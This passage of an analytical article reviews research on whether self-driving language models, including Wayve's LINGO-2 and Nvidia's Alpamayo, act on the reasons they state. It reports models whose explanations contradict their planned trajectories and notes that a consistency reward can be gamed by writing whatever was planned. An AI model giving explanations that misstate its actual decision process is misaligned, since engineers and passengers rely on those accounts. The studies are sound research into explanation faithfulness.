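Wayve began working on language for driving in 2021, after Kendall had at first told his team to focus on other things. When Sequoia Capital interviewed him in late 2025, a host suggested that the company was running its language model on the car's built-in computer. "We are," he replied, but he added that the published demonstrations ran "offboard" and that the computers in current cars made it difficult to run the model onboard. He expected Nvidia's Thor, the computer planned for Wayve's next development vehicle, to be large enough. He did not explain how running the demonstrations offboard fitted with LINGO-2's drive in London, though "offboard" may have meant any computer other than the kind built into production cars.

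According to a 2025 Ingenia profile of Wayve, LINGO lets the company's engineers "(and eventually passengers)" talk to the car, which implies that passengers could not yet do so.

Wayve says riders in the Uber service that began in London in September 2026 have a screen, available in 64 languages, on which they can start the trip and see the car's planned path. It does not list commentary among the screen's functions. Wayve's website places LINGO under Wayve Labs, its research section, and lists the Wayve AI Driver, the software in the Uber cars, as its product.

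The AI Driver may still benefit from language. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends distinguishing language used in training from language used for planning on the road and for explanations afterwards. Wayve could use language only in training, to get the better representations Kendall expects from it, without the car producing a sentence. These sources don't establish whether the network in the Uber cars was trained on language or produces any text that riders do not see.

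## Do driving models act on the reasons they give?

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether a driving model's stated reasons affect its driving, but on models other than LINGO-2. Like LINGO-2, these models take in camera images and use a language model to produce both text and a trajectory. The main difference is that most of them write their reasons before planning the trajectory, so the reasons could influence it. LINGO-2's commentary presumably follows its trajectory in normal driving, so it mostly could not. The models also differ from LINGO-2 in their training data and often in how they generate a trajectory, so their percentages do not apply to LINGO-2.

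### Editing the reasons

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on recordings of real driving. AutoVLA writes out its reasoning, then produces the trajectory as a series of action tokens. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 write a single sentence, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". A separate network then generates the trajectory from the language model's processing. ORION answers several questions about the scene, but its planner receives a numerical summary instead of the words.

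The researchers kept the images fixed, edited a model's reasons and had the model plan again. In the truck example, they changed the decision to "nudge right". Other edits deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. They measured the average distance between corresponding points on the old and new trajectories.

A trajectory can shift slightly when any word changes, even if the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its own reasons and subtracted the effect:

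$$\Delta = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

If the reversed decision moved a trajectory by 0.9 metres and the paraphrase moved it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the meaning would be 0.6 metres. For comparison, the researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far the trajectory moved. The table gives average distances, presumably in metres. The first two rows come from the 799 scenes of the DriveLM test set and the others from the 349 scenes of PhysicalAI-AV.

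| Model | Reasons deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Rewriting as a share of blanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 0.450 | 0.196 | 2.37 | 8% |
| ORION (DriveLM) | 0.178 | −0.018 | 2.41 | −1% |
| AutoVLA (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.667 | 0.261 | 2.58 | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.219 | 0.483 | 3.24 | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 (PhysicalAI-AV) | 0.005 | 0.639 | 3.28 | 19% |

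For Alpamayo-1.5, the ratio is 0.639 / 3.28, or about 19%. ORION responded no more to a contradictory decision than to a paraphrase. Removing AutoVLA's text affected it more than changing the decision did, so it seems to need some text without depending much on what the text means.

Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its reasons changed the trajectory about as much as paraphrasing them did, but substituting a contradictory decision changed it considerably more. One explanation is that the text normally repeats what the planner has already taken from the images, so the planner doesn't need the text but can still be misled when it is false.

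Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasons and driving weak. That is hard to dispute for ORION, but the 19% figure is harder to interpret, because blanking the cameras does not show how far the car would have moved if it had followed the changed reason. Changing a half-metre nudge from left to right requires a shift of only about a metre, while changing "stop" to "keep going" could require tens of metres. The measure also ignores direction, so a trajectory that moved the wrong way would count as a response.

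### Removing the object

The researchers also used an image-editing model to erase an object that a driving model had given as a reason for its action from every camera view, then ran the driving model again. They excluded edits that left traces, such as the glow of a removed car's tail lights. That left 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

None of the new reasons described the missing object as still present, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. But the trajectory did not always match the new reasons. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck gone, its new text described nudging left for a vehicle entering from the right, but its trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues give examples of these mismatches but no rate, so the test does not show how often the named object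 had influenced the plan.

### When the words and the driving agree

An unedited explanation can also be wrong about the action itself. In scenes where a model's explanation stated that it would go left or right, Manalu and colleagues checked whether its trajectory ended on that side. AutoVLA's explanation and trajectory agreed in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%) and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes (89%). The two agreed in only 71 of 155 scenes (46%) for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 (49%) for Alpamayo-R1, close to the 50% expected by chance.

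AutoVLA described its direction well, but changing its stated decision had little effect on its trajectory. This could happen if the words and the trajectory have a common cause. AutoVLA receives driving instructions, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the words "turn left" and a left turn without either affecting the other. Alpamayo-1.5's words had more influence on its trajectory, but they were apparently a poor guide to its direction. Agreement scores and editing tests therefore cannot replace each other.

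Bends in the road may have affected the Alpamayo results. The researchers determined the side from the trajectory's sideways position at its end, and they describe no correction for bends. Over a distance $s$ on a curve of radius $R$, a car that follows its lane moves sideways by about $s^2/2R$. On a bend with a one-kilometre radius, which most drivers would barely notice, that is 1.25 metres after 50 metres. A car that nudges half a metre right on such a left-hand bend would therefore end up on the left, and the test would count its correct statement as false. A car could also fail if it had passed the truck and returned to the middle of its lane by the end of the trajectory.

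AutoVLA's median DriveLM endpoints for "left" and "right" were 7.06 metres apart, so its trajectories look more like full turns at junctions, where bends in the road matter less. For Alpamayo-1.5 the difference was 0.01 metres. Curvature is unlikely to fully explain so small a difference, because if bends to the left and right were equally common, they should add scatter without removing the difference altogether. But with 155 scenes, that scatter could hide a difference of a metre. Measuring the trajectory against the centre of the lane would show whether curvature is the explanation.

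### Knowing causes and using them

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked whether models understand what causes driving behaviour. In one example, a car approaches a junction with a green light, a pedestrian near the crossing and a parked car. The light is a cause of the car going ahead, the pedestrian could make it stop by stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. They built 7,285 questions from scenes like this, including whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red.

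The best of the 13 models, a general-purpose one, scored 70.6%, and the best driving model scored 69.3%. Random guessing would score 45.8%. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9% and SimLingo 34.0%. Scores fell below chance partly because answers in the wrong format counted as errors. The questions are about why the recorded car behaved as it did, so a high score, like a high LingoQA score, would not establish why a model planned its own trajectory. Across the 13 models, the score was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the planned trajectories (−0.1).

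In a smaller experiment, Chembu and colleagues tested the models' own planning. They took a scene in which the car was accelerating through a green light and replaced the model's reasoning with five incompatible versions. One described a pedestrian approaching the crossing, another described a red light requiring an emergency stop, and the other three were instructions to accelerate, turn left or turn right. If the reasons had guided the driving, the trajectories should have diverged. With the images available, they stayed close together for both Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD, another driving model. When the researchers hid the images, OpenREAD's trajectories spread out, but Alpamayo-1.5's stayed close together even when the car's past motion was hidden too.

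Manalu and colleagues had found an influence in the same model. The two teams may disagree partly because they measured it differently. Chembu and colleagues judged the spread from plotted trajectories in a single scene, where a shift of 0.6 metres in a plan tens of metres long would be easy to miss. An average over 349 scenes can also include many with no response and some with a large one. The texts differed too. Manalu and colleagues edited sentences that Alpamayo-1.5 had written, while the five versions that Chembu and colleagues injected may have been unlike anything the model had learned to use.

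These differences do not fully explain why Alpamayo-1.5 did not follow a command to turn left when it was given no images or past motion. Either the injected text has no influence in such unusual conditions, or it did not reach the planner as intended. Manalu and colleagues checked their method by reinserting each model's unedited reasons in the same way. Their result is better evidence that the text has some influence, because the lack of a response in one scene cannot rule out an effect in others. Both studies suggest that the camera images matter far more than the text.

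### Training without reasons

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a set of about 50,000 examples from recorded drives and had GPT-4.1 write the reasoning behind each human driver's trajectory. They then trained versions of several models, leaving out the reasoning in some, the images in others, and in others the "priors", meaning the car's current state, its past motion and its navigation goal.

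Removing the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, while removing the priors lowered them sharply. A version given only the priors, with no view of the road and no written reasoning, matched or beat the full model. This is plausible because a car doing 50 km/h on a straight road will usually be doing about the same a moment later. LINGO-2 also receives its speed and route, so it may have been able to use a similar shortcut.

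Song and colleagues propose from these results the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis, which holds that current training produces reasoning as a by-product rather than as a step that determines the plan. Their evidence is consistent with the results for SimLingo, which drove about as well without commentary. But Manalu and colleagues point out that comparing separately trained models cannot establish whether a particular model uses the reasons it writes. A model trained with reasoning might rely on it even if another model learned to drive without it.

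Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several answers and training favours the ones that score best. This did not restore the link between the reasoning and the plan, but the rewards covered the plan's accuracy and the answer's format, and did not directly favour plans that followed from the reasoning.

### Why imitation leaves the words unused

Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026), in *Commit2Drive*, give a short proof of why a planner can learn to ignore a stated decision. Suppose it learns by imitating an expert driver, and training minimises

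$$J(P) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\ell\big(P(x, c(x)),\, a(x)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the scene, $a(x)$ the expert's trajectory, $c(x)$ the decision that describes it, $P$ the planner and $\ell$ the error. Each scene comes with one decision and one trajectory. A second planner could ignore the decision it receives, work out $c(x)$ from the scene and produce exactly the same trajectories in training. Its error would be identical.

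The proof shows only that imitation does not push a planner to use the words; the planner may still use them. The proof also does not cover what happens when someone supplies a different decision, since training never includes one.

Zhang and colleagues then tested SimLingo by changing its commentary, which the original comparison of driving scores had not done. They forced it to announce one of four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and sorted the resulting plans into the same four classes. On average, the plan matched the forced commentary on 32% of frames. A planner that ignored the commentary would match 25% of the time if all four decisions were tried on the same frames, so the commentary had almost no effect on the plan.

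The commentary did have some influence. Plans made after "accelerate" ended 3.1 m/s faster on average than plans made after "slow down". Removing the commentary changed the planned decision on 13.9% of frames, compared with 7.3% for rerunning the model with its usual random variation. But SimLingo's plans followed explicit instructions to stop, slow down or speed up on 94% to 100% of frames. Action Dreaming had taught it to act on instructions, and this carried over only weakly to its own commentary.

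### Can a loosely connected explanation still be useful?

An explanation may show what the model has perceived even if it has no effect on the driving. The object-removal test supports this, since the model's reasons changed when the object was removed.

Zhang and colleagues' results for ORION suggest how far an engineer could trust the text for this purpose. ORION has components that output the objects they detect, and its language model can answer questions about the same scene. In simulation, the detections correctly showed whether there was a hazard ahead 95.5% of the time, while the language model's answers were correct 87.0% of the time. The two disagreed on 12.9% of the frames the researchers could score, and the language model's answers were wrong in 84% of those disagreements. An engineer who can read the detections should therefore prefer them. The text is more valuable when a network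 has no such components, but it is also harder to check.

### Training words and driving to match

One way to make a model's driving and stated reasoning agree more closely is a consistency reward, which scores how well its trajectory matches that reasoning. A model that writes "slow down" but plans to accelerate gets a lower reward. Chembu and colleagues report that Nvidia used such a reward for Alpamayo, along with rewards for good reasoning and good driving. However, a model can increase its consistency reward either by planning what it wrote or by learning to write whatever it was going to plan anyway.

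The Alpamayo models give mixed evidence. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning and the R1 version they tested was not. All three edits that changed the stated decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory substantially, by 14% to 19% of the camera effect, while only one substantially moved R1's. But Alpamayo-1.5's stated direction was no more accurate than R1's. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward also damaged Alpamayo-1.5's causal understanding, because it scored 33.7 points below the general-purpose model they treat as its starting point. They base this on comparing three driving models and did not retrain any of them without the reward.

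Commit2Drive, Zhang and colleagues' own model, changes the training examples instead. The model first commits to one of the four speed decisions and a target, such as slowing to a particular speed, and the planner receives that commitment as numbers. For each scene, the researchers generated a trajectory for every safe, legal decision, not just the expert's. Action Dreaming had used the same idea for instructions, and Commit2Drive applies it to the model's own decisions.

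In simulation, Commit2Drive's stated decision differed from its planned trajectory on 1.8% of frames, compared with 80.1% on the same ten routes for MindDrive, the model it builds on. When the researchers forced a different decision, Commit2Drive's plan followed it at least 99% of the time. The alternative trajectories account for much of the improvement, since the mismatch rose from 2% to 25% without them. Commit2Drive also drove somewhat better, with a driving score of 78.5 against MindDrive's 73.2 in the researchers' own runs.

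The stated decision still differed from what the car then did on 52.4% of frames, because the model keeps replanning as it drives. SimLingo's figure on the same routes was only 19.4%, even though its commentary often contradicted its plan at that moment. A passenger, who sees only the car's movement, might well find SimLingo's commentary more accurate.

Commit2Drive also ties the trajectory to the decision, not to the reason for it. The planner receives "slow down" and a target speed, and would brake the same way whether the cause was the pedestrian or the van. What the model has perceived limits which decisions it may choose, but the fact that it brakes after choosing "slow down" doesn't show which object led to that choice.

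### Explanations drawn from the planner

Kenny and colleagues, researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional, introduced the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, published in *Nature* on 2 September 2026. CW-Net explains a learned planner's behaviour with concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and does not depend on a driving model writing its own reasons.

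In *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, Zewe (2026) reports that CW-Net translates the planner's internal reasoning into these concepts without changing how well the car drives. This ties the explanation to the processing behind the decision, which Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues tried to do with attention in 2018. The connection still needs testing, because a planner can represent a cyclist internally without the cyclist affecting its trajectory.

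Zewe describes the concepts as faithful, but the experiments in the article measured whether they helped people. On a private track, safety drivers predicted the car's behaviour more accurately with CW-Net's explanations, and a larger simulation study with non-experts gave similar results. Testing whether an explanation helps people predict the car's behaviour is more demanding than asking whether it sounds convincing. At the zebra crossing, a driver who read "approaching stopped vehicle" and nothing about a pedestrian would have reason to be ready to brake once the van moved off.
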